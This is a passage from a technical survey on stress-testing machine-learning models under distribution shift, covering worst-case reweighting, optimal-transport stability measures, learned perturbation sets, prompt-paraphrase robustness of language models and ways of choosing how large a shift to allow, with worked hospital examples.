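G is the gradient, the rate at which the loss starts to change as δ moves away from zero. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how this rate itself changes. In a conditional exponential family, both are covariances under the original distribution. The reason is that when s(Z; δ) = δ, the logarithm of a case's probability changes with δ at the rate

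ε = T(W) − E[T(W) | Z]

which is how far T(W) lies above its average for cases with the same Z. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate E[loss × ε], which is the covariance of the loss with T(W) among cases with the same Z, averaged over Z. A second differentiation gives the Hessian:

G = E[ cov(loss, T(W) | Z) ] and H = E[ cov(loss, εεᵀ | Z) ]

To estimate G, the evaluator fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each case and averages the products. For H, the evaluator averages the squared error in T(W), or the product of two such errors when more than one variable shifts. The calculation needs no density ratios. In the normal example, the variance of the estimate at δ = 3 is about 350/n.

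The laboratory simulation shows how far the approximation holds. (The arithmetic that follows is not in the paper.) Among healthy patients, having a test raises the model's error from 0% to 69%. Among sick patients, it lowers the error from 100% to 7%. The two effects partly cancel, and for a uniform change in testing the approximate error is

0.252 − 0.024δ + 0.037δ²

A small increase in testing therefore lowers the error slightly, while a large change in either direction raises it. At δ = −1.05, the limit from the last round of tightening, the formula gives an error of 32%, close to the true 31%. At δ = −2 it gives 45%, but the true error is 39%. At δ = −4 it gives 94%, but the true error is 48% and would stay below 50% even if testing almost stopped.

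Thams and colleagues prove a bound on this discrepancy for a uniform change in one variable. The bound is half the squared length of δ, multiplied by the largest amount by which the Hessian changes between 0 and δ. It is loose in the simulation, at about 3 percentage points for δ = −1.05 and 20 for δ = −2. It is also hard to calculate from real data because it requires covariances under the shifted distributions. The approximation can also err in the dangerous direction by underestimating the loss, as it did in a simulation where inputs and outcomes depended on the square of the shifting variable. The approximation is exact in the linear models of anchor regression because their squared error is a quadratic function of the shift.

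To find the worst shift, the evaluator maximises the quadratic over all δ whose length, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, is at most λ. This is called the trust-region problem in optimisation, and efficient methods find its true maximum even when the function has more than one peak. The methods also allow larger changes in some parameters than in others, provided that a single quadratic inequality describes the limit. Separate intervals for each parameter, like those in the rounds of tightening, don't meet this condition, but with only one or two parameters the evaluator can try a grid of values.

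### An experiment with face images

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They needed to know the true loss after any shift, so they used synthetic images. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and had it produce faces with chosen attributes. They also set the probabilities of the attributes, making baldness, for example, depend on age and gender.

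The shift could change the probability of each of eight attributes, such as baldness, lipstick and eyeglasses, separately for each combination of the attributes that influenced it, which took 31 parameters, all in log-odds. With λ = 2, one parameter could change by 2, or all 31 by about 0.36 each. Thams and colleagues ran the search twice on each of 100 simulated test sets of 1,000 images, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximising the importance-sampling estimate.

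The classifier's accuracy was 0.912 before any shift. It fell to an average of 0.874 under the shifts found by approximation and 0.889 under those found by importance sampling. The approximation found the shift that lowered accuracy more in 96% of runs, and it took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling. In a typical run, the worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. The classifier had evidently relied on both associations. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered accuracy as much.

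With larger limits, the accuracy dropped much further and both estimates became less reliable:

| Limit λ | True accuracy, shift found by approximation | Approximation's estimate | True accuracy, shift found by importance sampling | Importance sampling's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
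| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At λ = 8, the average drop under the shifts found by approximation was 23 percentage points. Importance sampling greatly overestimated the damage from the shifts it had selected, as one would expect from a search that favours estimates that are high by chance. But it estimated the damage from the shifts found by approximation to within about 2.5 points at every limit. Thams and colleagues therefore find it most reliable to search with the approximation and measure with importance sampling.

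This combination can still understate how far accuracy can fall. At λ = 10, it gives an accuracy of 62.5%, but the true accuracy under the shifts found by importance sampling was 59.6%. For limits above 6, an evaluator should run both searches and measure accuracy under each candidate shift on data not used in the search.

The experiment is good evidence about the search but weak evidence about the choice of form. Because every combination had its own parameter, the shift could produce any pattern of attribute probabilities, and only λ limited it. Nobody checked whether it is plausible for bald older women to be twice as common. The generator also produced images the same way before and after the shift, whereas a real change of camera or lighting alters the images themselves. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not immediately extend to such changes.

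### False confidence

The main objection, which Thams and colleagues raise themselves, is that the worst-case loss may be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the specified shifts leave out an important real change. Their procedure for tightening the set doesn't solve this problem, because each round only removes shifts. It protects the evaluator from rejecting a sound model because of an absurd shift, but it doesn't help the evaluator notice a missing one.

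A new limit can even rule out a realistic shift. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a hospital tests half of its patients regardless of whether they seem ill. The overall testing rate is the same as before, but the model's accuracy falls to 56%, well below the final round's worst case of 69%. Such a hospital is plausible, since the ordinary model in the sepsis study performed worst where doctors test widely instead of selectively. The shift requires δ₁ = −2, and the limits on δ₁ excluded it along with the absurd policy of testing only the healthy. An evaluator can guard against this by asking the experts about the mildest shifts that each new limit rules out, as well as the worst shift that remains.

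The procedure also makes it easy to stop at a convenient point. Worst-case accuracy rose from 16% to 69% over the three rounds although the model never changed, so someone who wanted the model to pass could keep tightening the restrictions until it did. Thams and colleagues would show the experts the shift and the loss together. It would be safer to have the experts judge the shift before they see the loss, and to publish the rejected shifts with the reasons.

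Past data can reveal some of what the experts overlook. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) suggests that the independence tests Avery and colleagues used to compare sites can also compare periods within past records. The form of a change can also be tested, because the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* doesn't assume that any of its candidate shifts is correct. If a uniform change in testing rates doesn't explain what happened at the last hospital, the evaluator has a reason to let the rates for sick and healthy patients change separately at the next one.

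## Covering inputs that the test data do not contain

The tests described so far only reweight cases that are already in the test data. They can't cover a new X-ray machine whose images are all darker than the old ones, a thermometer that starts to read half a degree high, or users who ask a language model a question in wording that nobody tested. A reweighting test can therefore be too strict and too lenient at the same time. It may reject a sound model over a mix of patients that no hospital would see, yet it doesn't check how the model performs when the X-ray machine changes.

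Limiting the test to shifts within a finite KL divergence of the test data can exclude even a trivial change in the inputs. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out that two distributions can be infinitely far apart in KL divergence although they produce the same samples with high probability. Suppose a laboratory reports results to one decimal place and a new analyser adds 0.01 to each. No new result equals an old one, so the divergence is infinite. Blanchet and Murthy use optimal transport instead. The analyst assigns a number to moving a unit of probability from one value to another, and the distance is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other. If that number is the squared difference between the values, the new analyser's results are only 0.0001 from the old ones.

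### A price for moving and a price for reweighting

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, build a stability measure that allows both kinds of change. The adversary may replace each test case ẑ = (x̂, ŷ), which starts with a weight of ŵ = 1, by a new case z = (x, y) with a new weight w. The cost is

c = θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · max(φ(w) − φ(ŵ), 0)

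where

d(z, ẑ) = ‖x − x̂‖² + ∞ · |y − ŷ| and φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1

The first term penalizes moving the input. The infinite factor prevents the outcome from changing. The second term penalizes reweighting, and φ(ŵ) is zero because every case starts with a weight of 1. Stability is the smallest average penalty at which the weighted average loss reaches a threshold r, with weights that average 1.

If θ₁ is infinite, the adversary can't alter any input. The average of φ(w) is then the KL divergence, so the result is θ₂ times the KL-based stability. If θ₂ is infinite, all the weights stay at 1 and the adversary can only alter inputs. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5 in their experiments, so θ₁ rises as θ₂ falls.

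As with the KL measure, a dual form reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number, h:

sup over h ≥ 0 of { h r − θ₂ ln E_P[ exp( m_h(ẑ) / θ₂ ) ] }

m_h(ẑ) = max over z of { h × loss(z) − θ₁ d(z, ẑ) }

Here h acts as a reward for each unit of loss, and m_h(ẑ) is the most the adversary can gain from a case after subtracting the penalty for moving it. Once the evaluator finds the best h, the most sensitive distribution follows from the same formula. Each case moves to the z that attains the maximum, and its weight is proportional to exp(m_h(ẑ)/θ₂). Cases that can be turned into errors with a small penalty gain weight, as do those that the model already gets wrong.

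For right-or-wrong losses, m_h(ẑ) is the larger of h − θ₁d\* and zero, where d\* is the squared distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong when the outcome stays the same. For a linear classifier, d\* is the squared distance to the decision boundary.

This example is not from the paper. The classifier again gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the intolerable error rate is 20%. Suppose that 50 of the correct cases lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from an error, that the other 850 lie far from any error, and that the penalty rates for moving and reweighting cases are both 0.4. The best h is about 0.152. The adversary moves the 50 borderline cases across the boundary and counts each as 1.25 cases. It counts each original error as 1.38 cases and each remaining correct answer as 0.94, which brings the weighted total to 200 errors in 1,000. The stability is 0.0062. A classifier with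 the same accuracy but no borderline cases has a stability of 0.0178, because the adversary can only reweight. Stability therefore distinguishes two classifiers that the KL test would rank as equal.

But the test remains at least as conservative about mixtures, because allowing inputs to move cannot raise the stability at a fixed θ₂. The evaluator would also have to restrict the weights, for instance by giving every patient in a group the same weight.

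The adversary also moves each case in the direction that is worst for that case, whereas a new instrument usually moves all cases in the same direction. Suppose the 50 borderline cases are 25 sick patients just above a diagnostic cut-off and 25 healthy patients just below it. An analyser that reads slightly high can push only the healthy patients over the cut-off, and it may correct some errors among the sick. The adversary raises the healthy patients' results and lowers the sick patients' results, which is a fair model of the worst case of random measurement error but a poor model of a calibration fault.

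For neural networks there is usually no formula for the best move, so Blanchet and colleagues look for it by changing the input in small steps that increase the loss. If this search misses the best move, the calculated stability is too high.

### Predicting income in California

Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to a small neural network that predicted, from 76 features in California census records, whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the network on 2,000 people and measured its stability on another 2,000. They compared three ways of training it: the ordinary way, on inputs altered to raise the loss (adversarial training), and with extra weight on cases with high losses (tilted training).

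With the threshold at an average cross-entropy loss of 3.0, adversarial training and tilted training both gave markedly more stable networks than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when the penalty for moving inputs was low, and tilted training did better when the penalty for reweighting was low. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the ratio of the two penalties, which someone has to choose. The result is weak evidence about real shifts, because each method trains the network against much the same change that the test applied when the method did well.

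In a second analysis, Blanchet and colleagues let the adversary change only one feature at a time. They set the threshold at an error rate of 40%, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25. The column recording whether a person is American Indian was among the five most sensitive features for both the neural network and a logistic regression, which led them to check accuracy by race. The network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% in the racial group where it was least accurate. On another 5,000 people, adversarial training that altered only the American Indian column improved worst-group accuracy more than training that altered all the racial columns.

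The feature scores thus revealed a real weakness, though a table of accuracy by race would have done so too. All the records came from California, so the study doesn't show whether the scores predict performance in another state.

Comparing these scores across models also needs care, because the adversary can always reach the threshold by reweighting alone. In a similar task about public health insurance, Blanchet and colleagues found a neural network less sensitive to its features than a logistic regression, but the network was also more accurate (71% versus 67%). At those accuracies, no feature's score can exceed about 0.0069 for the network or 0.0027 for the regression. (These limits are not in the paper.) The network's higher scores may therefore partly reflect its higher accuracy.

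### What the distance between inputs encodes

The distance d determines which new inputs the adversary can reach, and squared distance is often a poor guide to what is plausible. It depends on units, since a change of one degree Celsius gives a squared distance 3.24 times as large when the same column is in Fahrenheit. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but a plausible input and an impossible one can still be equally distant. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 120 over 80, and the standard deviations are 20 and 10. Raising both numbers by two standard deviations gives 160 over 100, which a cuff that is too small might produce. Lowering the first and raising the second by the same amounts gives 80 over 100, which is impossible because the first number is the peak pressure. Both changes have a squared distance of 8. If the impossible reading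 causes more errors, the adversary will choose it, and the evaluation will again be too conservative.

Moving an input a long way can also make its label wrong. If the adversary changes a sick patient's results until they look like a healthy person's, the label is still "sick", and the evaluation counts a reasonable prediction of "healthy" as an error.

Real before-and-after pairs can improve the distance. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, collect the differences between paired observations in a matrix Σ, the average of each difference multiplied by its own transpose, and then use the squared distance

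(x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y)

where I is the identity matrix and η sets how much the pairs count. Moves in directions that the pairs have taken become cheaper. In the blood-pressure example, suppose nurses measure the same patients with two cuffs, and the second cuff always raises both standardised values by 1. With η = 2, the cost of the plausible move falls from 8 to 1.6, while the impossible one still costs 8. (The blood-pressure example and its arithmetic come from no published study.)

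Naumann and colleagues tested the method on autumn bird migration in North America, matching birds' positions in each weekly snapshot to positions in the next. Matching by ordinary distance produced many east–west journeys, which are implausible in autumn. Adding the complete tracks of four birds gave mostly north–south routes. On hourly sensor records from a low-energy building, five true pairs cut the average matching error for a one-hour shift from 0.25 to 0.06. Five pairs with their partners shuffled cut it only to about 0.2, so most of the gain came from knowing which observations belonged together.

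These experiments reconstruct a shift between two known data sets, which is easier than bounding an unknown shift. For a worst-case test, the evaluator also has to raise θ₁, because the new distance is never larger than the old one. At the same θ₁, the new distance gives the adversary more freedom without penalizing any implausible move more heavily. In the example, a fivefold increase in θ₁ brings the penalty for the plausible move back to 8 and raises the penalty for the impossible one to 40.

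### Sets built from known changes

An evaluator who knows how the inputs might change can apply the change directly, for example by darkening every X-ray in the test set. Darzi and Marx (2025), in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts*, combine such transformations with reweighting in a training method called STAR. The adversary picks a transformation T that leaves the correct answer unchanged, applies it to the data, and then reweights the result within a limit ρ on some f-divergence D:

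sup over T, and over Q with D(Q || T(P)) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[loss]

If the only transformation is to leave the data alone, this is the ordinary unrestricted worst case.

The same set can serve for evaluation. The evaluator runs the fixed model on each transformed copy of the test data, finds the worst reweighting of each list of losses, and takes the highest result. With right-or-wrong losses, however, the free reweighting again reflects only the error rate, so it adds no information about which transformation is worst. It would be more informative to let only the mix of patient groups change after each transformation, so that the test covers, for example, dark images in a hospital with more elderly patients. (This variant is a suggestion, not part of STAR.)

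A list of transformations can miss cases between its entries, such as a brightness halfway between two tested levels. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that can cover these cases. It randomises the model's input within a space of transformations and proves a lower bound on accuracy for every shift up to a given transport distance in that space. The guarantee applies to the randomised model, so an evaluator can't use it to approve the original model without the randomisation.

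Sometimes the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a large US online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again. The training data came from customers who first bought between January and September 2012, when no discount exceeded 20%. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" offer. Large email discounts were associated with a higher chance of losing the customer before the offer and a lower chance after it. A neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 before the promotion to 0.676 after it.

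Duan and colleagues build a shift set for each source of data, such as a region or a period, with one limit on input changes and another on changes in the outcome given the inputs. To limit input changes, they measure how far a case moves in the network's internal features while its outcome stays fixed. To limit changes in the outcome given the inputs, they train a second model on data from another source and measure its loss on the altered cases. The adversary therefore searches for cases that the first model gets wrong but the second gets right. This is a useful check on plausibility because the changed relation between inputs and outcome has to resemble one that held in another source.

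Training against this set raised the average AUROC from 0.659 to 0.689 for the retailer's later customers. For deaths in intensive care, with each of four US regions held out in turn, it rose from 0.852 to 0.914. Because these results are about training, they don't show that the worst case over the set bounds the loss after a real shift. Duan and colleagues warn that the model may still fail if the shift goes beyond the differences among its sources. An evaluator comparing two models should define the distance with the same separate network for both, instead of each model's own internal features, because otherwise the models would face different shift sets.

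They also recommend stress tests that don't need an adversary, such as resampling groups of customers, hiding features to imitate missing records, adding structured noise, or changing the rule that assigns outcomes.

### Learning the set from paired examples

No one can write a formula for everything that fog or evening light does to a photograph, but it is possible to photograph the same scene in different conditions. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g on such pairs. It takes an image x and a list of numbers u and produces an altered image. The perturbation set of x contains every image that the generator can make from it with u no longer than ε:

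S(x) = { g(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

Wong and Kolter propose two checks on pairs kept out of training. The set should contain a close approximation of the real altered image, and images drawn at random from the set should tend to be close to that image. The first check alone isn't enough, because a set containing every possible image would pass it. The second penalises a set of mostly irrelevant images, but a worst-case search can still find a rare absurd image.

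The method was tested on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 12 kinds of blur, bad weather and digital damage. The limits on u come from the lengths that real damaged images needed. The smaller limit in the table covers a quarter of these images, and the larger one covers three quarters.

| Training | Accuracy on damaged images | Worst case, smaller limit | Worst case, larger limit |
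|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| On damaged images | 87.7% | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| Against the learned worst case | 90.3% | 72.1% | 55.6% |

The last two models differ by less than 3 points on real damaged images and by nearly 38 points in the worst case at the larger limit. In a second experiment, models labeled the materials in about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. A model trained on all the lighting conditions was 45.2% accurate on average and 27.1% accurate in the worst case at the largest limit. A model trained against the learned worst case was less accurate on average (41.7%) but more accurate in the worst case (35.4%).

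The last model in each comparison had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same generator that produced the test images. The generator can also blend fog with blur and pixelation, and nobody checked whether a camera would produce such a mixture. The worst case is again chosen separately for each image, so it is harsher than any single change in the weather or the light applied to all the images.

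### Rewording a prompt

For a language model, an input that the test data do not contain is often a rewording of a question that they do. The evaluator can write a list of rewordings and take the worst result, but must first decide which rewordings preserve the task.

*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the structural novelty of what language models write, compares one baseline prompt with five rewordings written by hand. The rewordings avoid words that openly ask for something unfamiliar, such as "extraterrestrial", and words that narrow the category, such as "animal". Either kind of word would change the task as well as its phrasing. Mistral Large 4's score moved furthest from the baseline. Its mean scores were 5.16 with the baseline and 7.40, 6.27, 7.67, 7.97 and 5.27 with the rewordings. The average over all six prompts, calculated here, is 6.62, which is 1.46 points above the worst score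 of 5.16. The baseline was the worst wording, so someone who had tested only that prompt would have reported the worst case as the model's ordinary score. The gap comes from the most sensitive model on a measure of novelty, so it does not estimate how much accuracy usually varies.

Writing rewordings by hand isn't practical for large benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to paraphrase 53,966 questions, with instructions to keep each one a question, and then validates the paraphrases. Any paraphrase that makes a question harder or changes its answer will count against the tested model, and a search for the worst case will tend to pick those paraphrases. People should therefore read the worst-case paraphrases before reporting the result.

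Many studies report only an average drop in performance. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. An average can hide large differences between rewordings, and the same rewording can affect models in opposite ways. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five older models on 120 tasks, using each original prompt and 26 paraphrases. Changes to word forms improved Command R+'s results on summarisation by 23.6% but lowered those of LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4% and Gemma 7B by 16.1%. An evaluator should therefore test every model on the same list of rewordings and find the worst wording for each.

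The worst case also depends on whether all the questions must share a wording. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with each of ten wordings, and its errors under different wordings are independent. Its accuracy is then 80% even with the worst single wording, but it answers only about 11% of questions correctly under all ten. (The figures here and below are illustrative.) A company that puts every question into one fixed template needs the 80% figure. The 11% figure describes users who always happen to choose a wording that fails for their question, whenever there is one, and it falls with every wording the evaluator adds.

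Chance can make even the first figure too low, as in the search for the worst δ. With 100 questions, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 74% on average, although no wording is worse than another. The evaluator should therefore measure the worst wording's accuracy on questions not used to choose it.

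## Choosing how large a shift to allow

After deciding which variables may change and in what form, a hospital must decide how far they may change. A radius in nats is hard to choose because the unit is unintuitive. In the three-group example, where only the mix of patients can change, the worst-case error is 15.3% within a radius of 0.1 nats and 17.8% within 0.2. A hospital that tolerates 17% would accept the model at the first radius and reject it at the second. (The hospital figures in this section are illustrative and don't come from a published study.) A subpopulation share is easier to picture but no easier to choose, because it also affects whether the hospital accepts the model. The worst-case error is 15% for a share of 50% and 20% for a share of 30%.

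Analysts often use statistical theory to choose a radius just large enough for the shift set to contain, with high probability, the distribution that produced the data. That radius covers only sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Even if the hospital could estimate last year's mix almost exactly from a million records, it would not know how much the mix could change next year.

Stability fixes the tolerable loss and finds the smallest shift that causes it, so no radius has to be chosen in advance. For the three-group hospital, the smallest change of mix that raises the error to 20% has a size of 0.306 nats and increases the share of patients with several chronic illnesses from 10% to 39%. Someone still has to judge whether that change could happen. The rounds of tightening that Thams and colleagues propose depend on the same kind of judgement.

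### Comparing with past shifts

The most direct support for such a judgement is a record of how far the data have moved before. Suppose that last year the mix went from 60/30/10 to 55/30/15. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old is

0.55 ln(0.55/0.60) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.013 nats

The dangerous shift has a KL divergence of 0.306 nats, which is 24 times last year's, but comparing square roots is fairer and makes it about five times as large. This is because KL divergence grows with the square of the change for small shifts. It is roughly half the sum of d²/p over the groups, where p is a group's share and d is the change in that share. For example, doubling last year's change, to 50/30/20, multiplies the divergence by 3.7.

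| Measure of the change | Last year | Needed for 20% error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.013 | 0.306 | 24 |
| Square root of KL divergence | 0.114 | 0.553 | 4.9 |
| Share with several illnesses, in percentage points | 5 | 29 | 5.9 |
| Log-odds of having several illnesses | 0.46 | 1.77 | 3.8 |

The last three rows differ, so the statement can't be more precise than "about five times". An evaluator who works with subpopulations can make the same comparison. The fastest-growing group became 1.5 times as common last year, and a share of 1/1.5, or 67%, allows for that much growth. The error reaches 20% only when the share falls to 30%.

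Whether five times last year's change is a comfortable margin depends on whether the yearly changes accumulate. If the share of patients with several illnesses grows by five percentage points every year at the expense of the healthiest group, the error passes 20% during the sixth year. If that share rises in some years and falls in others, the error will probably take much longer to reach 20%. A hospital that plans to use the model for a decade should therefore look at changes over ten years, if it has the records, as well as year-to-year changes.

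Small samples make past shifts look larger than they were. Two samples of 100 patients from the same population would show an average divergence of about 0.02 nats across three groups, which is more than last year's whole change. With samples of 1,000, the average falls to 0.002. The evaluator also has to measure the past shift on the same variables that the shift set allows to change. Adding variables such as age and ward can only raise the measured divergence, so a dangerous shift in three groups would look harmless when compared with a past shift measured across forty variables.

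The number of past shifts matters too. If next year's change comes from the same process as the earlier ones, it has a one in six chance of being larger than all of the last five, and a one in twenty chance of being larger than all of the last nineteen. Few hospitals have nineteen comparable years. The assumption also fails when something new happens, such as a merger with another hospital.

### Hard limits

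Sometimes the evaluator knows a limit that does not depend on the record. A specialist ward has a fixed number of beds, a licence restricts whom a clinic may treat, and a lender's contract may cap the share of loans of a certain type. Suppose the hospital's capacity limits patients with several illnesses to 20% of its total. If the other two groups keep their proportions relative to each other, the mix at the limit is 53.3/26.7/20 and the error is 13.3%. The error never reaches the 20% threshold, so stability is infinite.

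Doubling the hardest group's share of the test data is a shift of 0.044 nats, the same as this model's unrestricted stability. This raises the error rate by only a third, while an adversary who can upweight individual errors can double it with a shift of the same size.

The 13.3% figure assumes that the ratio between the two groups without a limit stays the same. If the healthiest group could shrink to zero, the mix would be 0/80/20 and the error 16%. An evaluator who relies on a hard limit should also check this case, because the number of beds doesn't limit the mix of the other patients.

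The limit may also not need to be exact. If the other groups can change freely, the worst-case error is 10% plus 0.3 points for each percentage point of patients with several illnesses, so it reaches 20% when they make up a third of the total. The hospital therefore needs to be sure only that their share will stay below a third, which is much easier to defend than a limit of 20% if a winter epidemic fills beds in other wards.

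### Limiting how many things go wrong at once

Many systems have a long list of quantities that could each go wrong, and worst-case evaluation assumes that all of them do. In operations research, *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) relaxes this assumption for planning problems in which a constraint, such as a budget, adds up n uncertain terms. Each term lies in a known interval around its expected value. The planner chooses a number Γ, now usually called a budget of uncertainty, and protects the plan against any Γ of the terms taking their worst values while the rest stay as expected. Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ = n protects the plan even if all the terms take their worst values at once.

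They also show how little protection is usually enough. If the terms vary independently and are as likely to be above their expected values as equally far below, the probability that the constraint fails is at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n))

The bound covers every outcome, including those in which more than Γ terms move, because some terms will move in the planner's favour. With 100 terms and Γ = 31, the bound is exp(−4.8), or about 0.8%. With a sharper bound in the same paper, a Γ of about 24 is enough to keep the probability near 1%. The required budget grows with the square root of n, so the plan has to protect a smaller fraction of the terms as the list gets longer.

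Suppose a hospital group uses a model in 100 wards of equal size. The model is wrong for 10% of patients, and the error in each ward could move up or down by as much as five points. The full worst case is a 15% error. With a budget of 31 wards, the worst case is 11.55%. Under the assumptions, the group's overall error will exceed 11.55% less than 1% of the time.

This result depends almost entirely on the terms being independent. If the 100 wards belong to ten hospitals, and a change of software moves every ward in a hospital together, only ten terms are independent. The same bound then requires protection against 9.6 of the ten hospitals to get the probability down to 1%, which gives an error of 14.8%. If all ten hospitals buy their software from one supplier, a single faulty update can produce the full 15%. Before using a budget, the evaluator should therefore list the causes that could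 move several terms at once and count each as one term.

### Requiring the shifted data to stay diverse

Another way to limit a shift is to rule out distributions that concentrate on a few kinds of case. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, take the worst case over all sufficiently varied distributions on a known domain of inputs. They measure variety by entropy, which is highest for the uniform distribution u and zero when one input out of a finite list always occurs. With H for entropy, the shift set contains every distribution q with

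H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ

where the entropy gap γ sets how much variety may be lost. At γ = 0, only the uniform distribution qualifies. As γ grows without limit, the worst case becomes the model's loss on its single worst input. The requirement is meant to keep natural inputs in the set and leave out adversarial ones.

Loukas and colleagues bound the worst-case error by a formula in the model's error r on uniformly distributed inputs. In simplified form, the worst-case error is at most the smaller of

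(γ + ln 2) / (−ln r) and r + √(γ/2)

A model with an error of 1% on uniform inputs could have an error of up to 37% at a gap of 1 nat. In a simulated task, an approximate search for the worst distribution found no error above the bound. The amount of training data needed for a low worst-case error rose sharply with γ.

Choosing a size is still difficult with this method. Loukas and colleagues concede that γ may be hard to define, but they avoid the problem in training because the best training distribution in their theory is uniform for every γ. An evaluator can't avoid the problem this way. The entropy gap of a distribution equals its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so their set is an ordinary KL set centred on uniform data instead of the test data. For right-or-wrong losses, the worst case over this set again ranks classifiers by a single error rate, the error on uniform inputs.

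Centring the set on a uniform mix instead of the hospital's actual mix can make it far too large. In the three-group example, the entropy of the hospital's 60/30/10 mix is 0.20 nats below that of a uniform mix. Any set that includes today's hospital must therefore allow a gap of at least that size, so it also includes a hospital where 64% of patients have several illnesses and the error is 28.5%. Requiring diversity is more natural when there is no typical mix to start from, as with a general-purpose model whose future users nobody can describe. When a hospital has good records, this requirement ignores its current patient mix, which is the most useful information the evaluator has.

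### Predicting the unseen part of a shift from the seen part

Past shifts and hard limits are easiest to find for recorded inputs. The evaluator can often obtain a new site's inputs before its outcomes and measure the input shift directly. The change in outcomes given those inputs remains unknown, and reweighting assumes it is zero.

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) tested that assumption on 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. Many Labs 1 covered findings in social science, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses, and the Pipeline project covered experiments on moral judgement. For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took pairs of sites and predicted the second site's estimate using all the data from the first site but only the participants'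 characteristics from the second, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They computed a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the second site's estimate 95% of the time, and counted how often it did.

Intervals that assumed no difference between the sites contained the second site's estimate too rarely. Intervals from two standard methods of adjusting for participants' characteristics did too, and sometimes did worse than those without adjustment because they underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also didn't reliably bring the first site's estimate closer to the second's. So outcomes also differed between the sites among participants with the same recorded characteristics, even though the laboratories followed the same protocol.

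Jin and colleagues then asked whether the size of the recorded change says anything about the size of the unrecorded one. To compare the two, they put both on a scale that doesn't depend on units. With L recorded characteristics X₁ to X_L, which they first make uncorrelated, the input shift is

t_X = √( average over l of (E_Q[X_l] − E_P[X_l])² / Var_P(X_l) )

This is the typical difference between the sites' averages, in standard deviations. For the conditional shift, let φ be the quantity whose average is under study and φ_P(X) its expected value given X at the first site. Then

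t_Y|X = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))

An evaluator would use the model's loss as φ. The numerator is the part of the change in average loss that the inputs don't explain, and the denominator is how much individual losses vary around their expected values.

On this scale, the input shift was larger than the conditional shift most of the time. Both tended to be larger between a US site and a foreign one than between two US sites, and both differed from one hypothesis to the next, but the relation between them held up. The ratio of conditional to input shift was distributed much like a normal variable, for which Jin and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of, for example, 0.75. With that value, the ratio would lie between −1 and 1 about 82% of the time and between −1.47 and 1.47 about 95% of the time. (These two percentages follow from the normal distribution and are not in the paper.)

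The finding seems to contradict earlier work in which conditional shifts caused most of the drop in performance, such as when Cai and colleagues applied a West Virginia employment model in Maryland. The results differ because they use different scales. A large input shift can have little effect on the average loss if the characteristics that change hardly affect the loss. Jin and colleagues report that the pattern appeared only after they standardised both measures.

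They turn the relation into an interval in three steps. First, they reweight the first site's data to match the second site's characteristics, which gives a central estimate. Next, they compute t_X from the characteristics alone. Finally, they multiply t_X by the residual standard deviation and by a range for the ratio, such as −1 to 1, and add the result to the central estimate. These intervals contained the second site's estimate as often as intended.

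The worst-case method in the comparison assumes a limit on the conditional shift and uses the most harmful shift within it. Its intervals also had valid coverage but were far wider. Even this result overstates how well the method would do in practice, because Jin and colleagues set the limit using data that an analyst would not have.

### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues use a model to explain why a change in age or income should predict a change in something nobody recorded. In their model, many small random changes produce the shift, with no adversary involved. They divide the possible combinations of the recorded characteristics X and all the unrecorded characteristics that matter, U, into M small pieces of equal probability. They then multiply the probability of each piece by its own random positive number, drawn independently, and rescale so that the total is 1. The result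 is the new site's population.

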